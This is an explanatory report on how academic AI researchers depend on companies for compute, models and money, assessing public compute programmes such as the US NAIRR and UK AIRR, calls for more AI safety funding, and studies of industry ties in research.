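# Public Compute, Public Funding and Model Access as Remedies for Academic Dependence on AI Companies

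## What academic AI researchers depend on companies for

University researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence often rely on AI companies for compute (the processing power needed to train, run or study AI models), models and money. Three proposals aim to reduce that reliance. One is public compute, chiefly through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers computing, data and models. Another is more funding for research on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for in *Science* in 2024. The third is to give outside researchers access to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. All three would give academics more resources, but would not necessarily make them more independent, meaning able to choose a question, carry out the work and publish the result without a company's consent.

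Compute mostly means GPUs, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models. Universities can buy GPUs or rent time on a cloud company's machines, and companies also donate cloud credits, which researchers can spend on using their computers or models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and, with enough compute, run, inspect and modify it. A closed model stays on its company's servers, so a researcher sends it inputs through an API (a programming interface, usually paid) and generally sees only the outputs. Companies also fund academics through grants, faculty awards, PhD fellowships and conference sponsorship. A joint post at a university and an AI company can give a researcher compute, model access and funding together. Joint posts also keep some researchers at universities who might otherwise leave entirely for industry, the "brain drain" that the task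 force behind NAIRR warned about.

Depending on a company can make researchers less independent, even if the company makes no threats and nobody acts in bad faith. A company that controls something a project needs can attach conditions, such as a right to approve papers before publication, or take it away by closing an account or not renewing a grant. A researcher who knows this and is thinking about her next project may drop a question the company would dislike, or soften the wording of her answer. This influence disappears if she can get the same thing elsewhere or the company can't take it away.

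Other processes can produce a result that looks the same. A researcher short of compute may move to a topic that needs less of it, with no company involved, and more compute from any supplier would help her. A company may also fund people who already work on what interests it, which shifts the field as a whole without changing any individual's mind. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) raises the possibility of such selective funding, and of graduates drifting towards topics likely to get them hired. It adds that these influences often go undisclosed, which makes them hard to measure.

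### Three tests for a remedy

It follows that the size of a grant or a computer says little about independence. The useful questions are these:

1. Who owns the resource?
2. Who decides which researchers get it?
3. Who can withdraw it, or restrict what researchers publish with it?

A university that buys its own cluster holds all three powers over it. When a company donates cloud credits and a public agency distributes them, the company gives up only the choice of recipients. The company that makes an open-weight model decides whether there will be a successor, but it does not choose who downloads the model and cannot switch off a copy on a university's machines.

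### How scarce compute is

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest count of who publishes such research and with what computing resources. From 34,828 papers accepted by eight machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2022 and 2024, the team selected 5,889 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Adding rejected and withdrawn submissions to one of the conferences, ICLR, brought the set to 6,517. The team used a language model to extract details of chips and funding from the text, and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

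Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. These figures are based on limited reporting, since only 16.5% of papers gave a GPU count. Where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's own answer, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than they reported in the paper, apparently in part for experiments they left out.

Academia produced far more of the papers than industry (4,851 to 1,425, going by the senior author's affiliation), although Google and Microsoft each produced more than any single university. But only 13.3% of the papers, academic and industrial together, dealt with pre-training, the initial large-scale training that gives a model its general abilities, and those papers reported significantly more GPUs than the others. Nearly half dealt with inference, which means running existing models. Researchers most often used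 Meta's open-weight Llama models, followed by closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series. Much of this work therefore depends on companies for the models it studies, though the dependence is milder with Llama because Meta cannot take back a downloaded copy.

Hao and colleagues found that only 15.3% of the papers disclosed their funding, so readers cannot tell who funded the rest. Among papers that named a type of funder, 85.5% had government money, 29.3% had corporate money and 10.3% had foundation money. Some had several sources.

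The gap between universities and companies looks far wider in AI models than in papers. Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. It also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no cloud-computing budget.

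Those survey figures match the ones in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed only 50 people at 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students, recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack in April 2024. Lacking a cloud budget does not necessarily mean lacking money, because owning hardware is cheaper. The paper puts the price of a machine with eight A100 GPUs at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve the equivalent on Amazon's cloud for five years. Most respondents used clusters provided by their own institutions, which is about as independent as compute gets. However, two thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower, and 41% said that it could not spread a job across several machines. Such hardware can still do more than many academics assume. By the paper's measurements, four A100s could train Pythia-1B,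 a small language model, in 18 days, while the original run took 64 GPUs three days.

Papers that use fewer chips can still be widely cited and win awards. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For papers that reported both the model and number of their GPUs, it measured hardware capability as the number of GPUs multiplied by the chip's theoretical peak speed. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure held 84–90% of all reported capability but only 27–32% of citations and 20–33% of paper awards. A tenfold increase in hardware capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding hardware capability to the statistical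 model raised the share of variation in rank that it explained by less than half a percentage point.

These associations are drawn only from published papers. They leave out experiments that nobody at a university could afford to run, so they cannot show that scarce compute is harmless. Citations also measure attention, and a highly cited researcher can still depend entirely on companies. Chen and colleagues raise a related problem, which is that a study conducted entirely through a company's API may report no hardware even though it relies heavily on the company's hardware. They conclude that the divide increasingly concerns access to models, budgets and the transparency of platforms, as well as ownership of GPUs.

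Researchers' own accounts give less support to the view that compute is the main constraint. *Resource Democratization*, a survey with more than 500 participants, found more concern about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between academics and industry researchers. In an interview with the website AIhub, the survey team suggested that academics without much compute have already chosen subfields and projects that do not need it. If they are right, the lower concern about compute is poor evidence that academics chose their topics freely, because they answered the survey after adapting their work to the compute they had.

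### Whether company ties change the research

Many studies count ties between academics and technology companies, but few compare the work of academics with and without such ties. None of the main comparisons on AI isolates an effect of the tie itself.

Serious efforts to count how many academics take technology company money began with *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies spent decades funding outside research while steering it away from the effects of smoking, and their motives became public only through litigation. To measure technology companies' funding, Abdalla and Abdalla checked the web pages and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from a large technology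 company. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%). They could not classify another 118 people, so the confirmed share of the whole faculty was 29%.

The Abdallas argue that companies come to act like a granting body, and that faculty adjust their proposals to what the companies will fund, even if neither side means to manipulate anything. They also describe people who hold posts in both industry and academia. The Vector Institute in Toronto, which got about a third of its money from industry, had a Google vice president and the heads of AI at other companies among its faculty. The Abdallas thought the institute was conspicuously quiet about ethical problems that its funders caused, but conceded that the funding was not necessarily the reason. This evidence shows that researchers are exposed to company influence, but the Abdallas did not compare company-funded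 papers with others. They also say they cannot prove intent, because lawsuits had opened the tobacco industry's files but not the technology companies'.

The other standard reference is a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Their institution presents it in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. Industry hired almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and its share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out". The article gives strong evidence on who holds the resources, but it does not test what academics who take company money do differently.

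More recent counts have the same limit. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found at least one author with an industry affiliation on 27.65% of 58,687 language-processing papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They hold that a joint post is a conflict of interest by definition, because the researcher owes someone her judgment and also has an interest that tends to make it less reliable. They add that having such a conflict does not mean acting on it. Researchers do not always disclose company ties, even when writing about AI policy. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), one AI policy article had seventeen authors, five of whom did not disclose their company affiliations, including Meta's vice president of AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg's evidence that funding is associated with different conclusions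 comes from other fields. In nutrition, for example, one review found favourable conclusions about seven times as likely in studies fully funded by industry as in studies without industry money.

Two studies from 2025 look at what AI papers contain. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) identifies funders from the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. In those papers, 77% of citations went to just ten fields of study, against 75% for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% for papers with no funding, so their range was slightly narrower. Company-funded papers also cited one another somewhat more than other papers cited them, but this tendency to cite within the group was even stronger in the other two groups. The pattern is weak, and it could result from companies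 choosing which topics to fund, without any researchers changing their plans.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six US universities. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and had left work on ethics and bias to the universities. Both groups largely neglected high-stakes questions about deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use, which 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers addressed. This compares company staff with academics, but the argument about dependence requires comparing academics who have company ties with those who don't. Strauss and colleagues address dependence more directly when they say that academic partnerships typically constrain access tightly and require company approval for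 publication. Where approval is required, the company can veto publication, so its influence doesn't have to be inferred from citation patterns.

The most detailed study of how industry ties relate to the content of research covers social media, where platforms control the data much as AI companies control their models. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) traced the links of 1,210 authors to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft across 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About 49% of the articles had a tie recent enough to require disclosure, but a reader could have spotted a tie from the article itself in only 20%. The study then grouped the articles into five topics by the references they shared. In three topics, the proportion of articles with ties was about what would be expected by chance. Articles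 with ties were over-represented in work on misinformation sharing, which leaned towards experiments on people who share false headlines, and under-represented in work on the dynamics of the platforms.

That is the pattern one would expect if company support drew attention away from products and towards users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot definitively show that it did. Selection would explain the pattern about as well, and it is plausible because company ties were so concentrated. Only 21% of authors had any, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), some experts doubted the rigour and neutrality of research from companies, but these perceptions don't settle the question. The article also stresses the value of industry's deployment data and talent.

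Bosten and Kleinberg propose comparing what individual academics publish before and after they take up a company affiliation, which could help separate influence from selection. They released a dataset of papers and affiliations that could support such a study, but did not carry it out.

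## The US National AI Research Resource and its UK counterpart

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research, to set up a task force on a shared National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Its twelve members, drawn equally from academia, government and private organisations, began work in June 2021. In January 2023 the task force published its plan for NAIRR, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*.

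The task force wanted to close an "access divide" between the well-resourced companies and universities that had the compute and data for advanced AI research and everyone else. Its four goals for NAIRR were to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. Independence from companies was not among these goals. The intended users included start-ups and small businesses as well as universities and non-profits.

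NAIRR would have an operator running one portal, through which researchers could reach machines, data and software from many providers. Federal agencies would choose the providers through funding competitions and pay them. The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart, to keep the hardware up to date. The operator would get $55–65 million a year.

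The government would have paid the providers, which matters for independence. A company that sold computing to NAIRR would have been a supplier under contract, whereas a company that donates computing can decide each year whether to continue.

### The pilot

As of February 2024, Congress had appropriated no money for the full NAIRR, according to NSF's *All About The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Effort* (2024). NSF and ten other agencies had nevertheless launched a pilot that January, on President Biden's orders. AIP's *FYI: Science Policy News* reported that an NSF official told a House committee the agencies were paying for it out of existing resources, with in-kind contributions from industry. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024) named 25 outside partners, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, so the pilot relied partly on the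 companies that academics already depended on.

Microsoft offered $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and support, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and societal effects, and Anthropic pledged access to its models for a few researchers. The dollar figures make the gifts look larger than they are. At the Amazon prices that Khandelwal and colleagues collected, $20 million would reserve about 30 machines with eight A100 GPUs each for five years. The same money would buy at least 100 such machines, not counting electricity and staff. Nvidia's offer was still generous to each project. TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, reported that researchers got at least four of Nvidia's DGX machines to themselves for at least a month, with technical help. A DGX machine normally holds eight GPUs, so each project had at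 least 32, while a typical academic can use four at a time.

The public contribution was small by industry's standards. *The NAIRR Pilot: Estimating Compute* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that the first six public systems together had about the power of 5,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Meta alone intended to buy more than 350,000 by the end of that year. Summit, an ageing supercomputer due to shut down in October 2024, accounted for 87.5% of the six systems' total.

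NAIRR projects also got only a fraction of these machines' time. CSET counted allocations of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which the six systems could complete in about ten days at full theoretical speed. That was probably enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4, and many projects had to share it. The cloud company Voltage Park, in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, later promised a million hours on H100s. At full theoretical speed, those hours would roughly equal all the public computing time that CSET had counted. Companies gave in dollars, chip-hours and access to models, so their share of the pilot cannot be calculated precisely, but it was clearly substantial.

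### How NAIRR allocates its resources

A researcher applies with a proposal of less than three pages, as Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) explain in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*. At least two reviewers judge whether the proposal fits the programme's focus areas, is feasible and needs the resources, and whether the team has enough experience. A committee then matches successful proposals to resources and can change the amount or type. Applicants hear within three months. Successful applicants have a year to use the resources and must make the products of their research openly available.

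Every provider, including each company, has a representative on the matching committee, so a company can take part in deciding who uses its donation. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the non-government partners. This lets someone look for flaws in a company's open-weight model on a government-funded computer without the company seeing her proposal, unless she also needs donated credits or access to a closed model.

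Companies also have their own preferences about projects. Microsoft offers its larger A100 clusters to select projects in "AI for science", and prefers those that can start immediately and keep the GPUs fully busy. This favours teams whose code already works at scale, though it seems a sensible way to manage expensive hardware. Someone auditing a model, who might need many GPUs for a few hours and then none for a week, would be a poor fit. NAIRR also has "deep partnerships", in which a company collaborates on selected projects and expectations vary by partner.

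In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "On Pause". They gave no reason, but the donated credits may have run out. A researcher who had planned her work around one of those clouds had to find other compute, which would not have happened if her university had owned the machine.

Demand for the pilot exceeded supply, though perhaps by less than one might expect. Undated slides from the NAIRR Pilot show more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. Some of the remaining requests may have been weak or still under review, and the count excludes people who did not apply because they expected to be rejected. The slides also show only 80% of partners' resources in use, so a shortage of donations cannot have been the only limit.

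Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states by September 2026. But a university with a supercomputing centre and experienced support staff can write a better technical proposal than a small college can. Allen and Taufer ask whether the permanent programme will reach researchers at institutions with fewer resources, and whether those researchers will know how to use it. NAIRR also does not pay for the research itself. A professor who wins an allocation still needs a grant to pay her students, and that grant may come from a company.

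The government's priorities also affect the research. When the pilot began, its first priority was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By January 2026 most of its focus areas concerned using AI for science, and "interpretability, security and trust" was part of one item. The goals Bruch gives for the permanent programme do not include diversity of talent, and the deputy director of its new Operations Center describes the center as specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A researcher who uses public compute to avoid a company's preferences may therefore find that the government does not favour her topic.

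### From pilot to permanent programme

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a national portal, coordinate public and private providers, train and support users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the permanent programme.

The award comes to $7 million a year, about an eighth of the $55 million at the low end of the task force's range for the operator. It does not pay for machines. The task force did not expect the operator to buy them either, but it wanted another $2.25 billion for them, or $375 million a year.

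In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which universities, state and local governments, companies and philanthropies will work together to expand access to compute. Even if all of that money went to computing, the hubs and the Operations Center together would come to about 5% of the task force's budget. This comparison somewhat understates NSF's support, because NSF also funds supercomputers that NAIRR researchers use through separate programmes, including a large new facility at the Texas center. But those programmes have their own end dates, and Allen and Taufer point out that NSF's award for ACCESS, the system that allocates time on many of its supercomputers, ends in 2027.

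The CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2023 and again in 2025, would write NAIRR into law. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (June 2025) still described NAIRR as not fully authorised or appropriated. NSF did not mention a new law or a dedicated appropriation when it announced the Operations Center. Authorisation alone would not fund NAIRR, since Congress appropriates money separately. Without a dedicated appropriation, NAIRR has to compete with NSF's other commitments for money and keep asking companies to donate.

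### The UK's publicly funded machines

The UK spent first on hardware, starting its AI Research Resource (AIRR) with £250 million and two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Both supercomputers serve academics, other public researchers and small and medium-sized companies, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026).

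AIRR also involves companies. The UK government (2025) lists Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Nvidia, Intel and Dell as partners, alongside the two universities and the national research funder, UKRI. But a company that has sold a chip has much less control over its use than a company that donates cloud credits. Nvidia can set the price of its next generation of chips, but Isambard-AI will keep running even if Nvidia objects to research done on it.

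In November 2026 the UK government published an evaluation of AIRR's set-up and first phase by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the evaluators called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. The vast majority of surveyed users said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access, and about two fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

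This is good evidence that the machines work and that researchers use them. It is weaker evidence of how much AIRR changed, because users who had received free computing and might want more had good reason to speak well of it. A survey of users also leaves out applicants AIRR turned down and researchers who never applied. London Economics found that capacity met demand during the period it studied, but that capacity already appeared to be constraining demand as the government allocated more computing time, particularly to start-ups through its Sovereign AI venture fund.

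Neither the evaluation's published aims nor the findings that Salmon reports cover independence from companies. A procurement notice, bidstats' *PS24280*, describes the £265,224 contract as a test of whether AIRR improved access to compute and led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption of AI and safer AI. The evaluators counted easier partnership between academia and industry as a benefit. It may well be one, but someone measuring independence would want to know more about those partnerships. The evaluators could have asked users whether they would otherwise have relied on a company's cloud, or whether AIRR had let them study a question that a company would not support.

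The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets out a plan to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion, but demand may grow faster. Salmon also reports a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that UK demand for AI compute will rise roughly thirtyfold, from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Technopolis estimates that national programmes now meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced compute. This seems inconsistent with the forecast, since Isambard-AI running continuously could supply only about 48 million chip-hours a year, or around 0.1% of the lower starting figure. The 15% presumably measures something other than a share of those hours. The growth forecast also warrants caution, partly because the survey behind the research probably over-represented users of national facilities.

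The expansion may also change who owns the machines. UKRI plans to spend £36 million on upgrading Dawn and up to £250 million, separate from the first £250 million, on cloud capacity for AIRR. If AIRR rents that capacity from companies, it will still have a contract and a choice of suppliers, which will put it in a stronger position than a programme that relies on donations. But it won't have a machine it can keep using after the money runs out. The drawback of owning machines is that they age. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the main ranking of the world's supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

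### Could a public machine train a frontier model?

Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training AI. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, which is reasonable for a large and well-organised run, the whole machine would perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 540 days, during which nobody else could use the machine. A project with a tenth of the machine would need almost 15 years.

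In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic says that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. A single training run of that size is therefore closer to the reach of a national supercomputer than the size of companies' data centres suggests. But the figure covers only the main training run. A university team would also need the company's data, algorithms and engineers, and enough compute for the experiments that come first.

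The US machines would take longer. The federally supported systems that Dahan and colleagues list for NAIRR together have about 1,360 chips of the H100 generation, plus many older ones. At the same speed per chip, those 1,360 chips would need almost six years for the same run. They are also spread over five systems, which would make it hard to use them all for one run, and researchers outside NAIRR use them too.

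Most academics do not want to train a frontier model. Hao and colleagues found far more papers on running existing models than on pre-training new ones. A few dozen recent GPUs are enough for many experiments on open-weight models, including experiments on their internal workings, and both countries' machines can supply them. CSET considered it an open question whether the NAIRR pilot would help to close the gap with well-resourced companies. The gap in the ability to build frontier models is still very wide, and public compute is more likely to give academics enough capacity to study other people's models properly than to close it.

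### What the donations do to independence

AIRR's existing machines do well on the three tests of independence. Public money paid for them, two universities host them, public bodies allocate the time, and no company can take them back. The public machines in NAIRR do about as well if the researcher asks to stay invisible to companies. The donated part of NAIRR does worse because the donating company owns the resource, has a representative on the committee that matches it to projects, and can stop offering it. The requirement to make research products openly available helps here because it works against private conditions on publication.

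The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, objected to this kind of arrangement before the pilot existed. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), written with the research institute Data & Society, it argued that a national resource built on large companies' infrastructure would entrench their power instead of spreading it. The worry applies even to gifts without conditions, because a team that spends a year building its software around one company's cloud has a reason to stay when the free credits end, and may then have to pay or ask for more.

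NSF replies that working with companies lets researchers "benefit from rapidly evolving AI capabilities". This argument has some merit, because public supercomputers take years to plan and fund, while a company can offer its newest chips as soon as it has them. Companies can also offer access to their closed models, which no public machine can provide. The pilot's partners include OpenAI and Anthropic for this reason, although donated credits do not necessarily give access to the newest or least restricted versions.

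The reply is more convincing for models than for compute. A government that wants current chips can buy them, or rent them under a contract that protects researchers, as the task force proposed in 2023. The pilot relies on donated compute because the money to do this never came.

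## The call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety

The second proposal is more research funding, which public compute allocations do not include. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, or research that makes models more powerful. They suggested that governments could offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a result once it exists, in addition to ordinary grants.

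The proposed safety funding would support work on problems such as overseeing models that can produce false but convincing output, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, and understanding how they work internally. It would also support reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, and defending against people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Bengio and colleagues argue that these problems probably won't be solved unless somebody works on them directly. Training a bigger model with more compute can make it more capable, but they do not expect it to make the model safe. They also think researchers have neglected safety, and cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern it. Without breakthroughs, developers will have to either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who take that risk. They think preparing too early would do far less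 harm than being unprepared.

These are reasons to spend much more, but they don't explain why the figure should be a third. Bengio and colleagues do not derive it from an estimate of what the research would cost. The 1–3% doesn't do much to justify it either, because it counts papers, and a company may do a lot of safety work that it never publishes. Bengio and colleagues also don't define an AI R&D budget, and the sum could change enormously depending on whether it includes the compute for training new models.

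### Who would control the money

Under the funding passage, a company's spending on its own safety staff counts towards the target just as a public grant to a professor does, so the money does not have to be independent of companies.

Suppose a company with an AI research budget of $9 billion and a public funder with $600 million both meet the target by spending exactly a third on safety. The company controls its $3 billion, which is 94% of the combined safety money, so it chooses the research questions and decides what its staff may publish. The funder's $200 million can go to independent researchers.

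The company's $3 billion could even weaken academic safety research, because the company would probably use some of it to hire professors and PhD students away from universities. That might still improve safety, which was Bengio and colleagues' goal, because company researchers can work directly on the most capable models. But it would do little to help outsiders check the company's work.

Prizes and advance market commitments have a different drawback for academics: they pay after the work is done. A mathematician could do prize-winning work with very little money, but a team planning an expensive experiment would first need a backer. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to monitor the use of supercomputers, but they do not ask governments to provide public compute for academics.

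At least seven of the 25 authors disclosed ties to companies. Jeff Clune was a senior research adviser to Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined the company after the manuscript was written. Gillian Hadfield advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023. Four others had founded or held senior posts at smaller AI and technology companies, including Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of Mobileye, which develops driving technology.

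Disclosure lets readers take these ties into account, but they can't tell from it whether the ties affected the paper. The proposals are mixed evidence. Bengio and colleagues want governments to hold companies liable for foreseeable harms and to be ready to halt AI development, which doesn't seem to favour the companies. But a company would probably find it easier to accept a target it can meet entirely in-house than a levy to fund outsiders. Several of the authors also work on AI safety, so they stood to gain from more funding for it, whoever paid.

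### What companies spend

There seems to be no reliable public figure for what any leading AI company spends on safety, so outsiders cannot check whether one has reached a third. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, which means making it do what people intend. Because the pledge covered only compute already secured, it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total as the company acquired more.

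Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that devotes 5% of its compute to safety, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. The 5% is assumed for the scenario, not measured. Gan also cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure doesn't show how much went to safety.

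Gan mainly asks who should give up compute if a regulator wants more of it to go to safety. Taking it from capability research slows development, which leaves more time for safety work but makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that development was using. If customers could use that compute as soon as development finished, the delay would hurt them a lot, and in Gan's baseline it does less harm to take compute from customers in the first place. If they couldn't, capability research should give up some compute too. At the proportions in the 73% accounts, taking it from capability research does less harm in both cases. These answers assume a period of very fast AI progress, but Gan shows that the choice of what to cut matters, and Bengio and colleagues don't say what a company should cut to spend a third on safety. Whatever it cuts, the company still owns the chips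 and runs the research.

### Public and philanthropic funds

In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, set up the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The fund began with over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

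Companies supplied part of the money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It also lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business as backers but doesn't give the amounts they contributed. The other backers it lists include public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia, and several philanthropic funders and investors.

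A researcher funded through the Alignment Project is still better protected than she would be with a grant directly from OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence which projects are selected. This is credible because the proposals had already been through expert review when OpenAI announced its grant. Anthropic and Amazon, however, had backed the fund from the start, and Amazon provides the grantees' dedicated compute, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. AISI distributes the money, but the companies can decide not to contribute again.

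The fund may not have another round soon. In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) said a second round would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. This makes it hard for a professor to plan several years of work around the fund.

In the United States, NSF awarded $10.9 million through an earlier programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its partners were two philanthropic funders, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, the latter of which recommended a $5 million grant for it. No AI company was a partner, which made the programme more independent than the Alignment Project, but NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

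NSF's newer programme gives companies a larger role. In 2026 NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced AI Forge, which will fund university teams to do national security research on interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs), control, and robustness against attack. Eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped draw up its 15 research challenges, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In *AI Forge*, DARPA tells companies that the programme lets them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent".

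A governing council chooses the projects, which last a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, gives a cap of $1.5 million per project in the first cycle, excluding cloud computing. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, and only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Teams should release their results under open-source licences, which makes it harder for a sponsor to keep them private. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

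Philanthropies also fund safety research. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, invited proposals in 2026 for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI, according to Oregon State University's notice *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. The notice does not give the size of the fund.

### Fewer grants from NSF

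Ordinary NSF grants have become harder to win, and they matter more to many US academics than any of these programmes. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, while the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the share of proposals funded fell from 26% to 19%. NSF counts 8,377 competitive awards from 43,532 proposals that year. The AAU, an association of research universities, cites a count of about 8,650 by Grant Witness, a non-profit that tracks US research funding. Even this higher count was the lowest since 1985.

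The next year was worse. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* story, reported that NSF was expected to make about 6,100 new grants in fiscal 2026, 46% below the 2021–2024 average. NSF had put $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account that its main grant programmes could not use. AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) reported that the agency left $1 billion unspent.

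Part of the fall comes from NSF now mostly paying grants in full at the start, when it used to pay many in yearly instalments, so the same budget covers fewer new grants. Researchers who win one may be more secure than before, but more researchers get nothing and find it harder to refuse a company's offer.

These figures cover all of science, and AI may have done better than most fields. Wen reports that the few new grants in NSF's social science division went mainly to AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while sociology, political science and economics had received none by late August. Someone studying the ethical use of AI might well come from one of those last three fields.

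### Objections to the proposal

A company could reach a third largely by relabelling work it already does. A model that reliably follows instructions and copes with unfamiliar situations is safer but also easier to sell. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure compute but find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

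But some research is clearly about safety, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A public funder can read each proposal and judge what it is for, so relabelling other work as safety research is mainly a problem for the companies' part of the target. Companies could make their part more credible by publishing a list of the projects they count as safety research.

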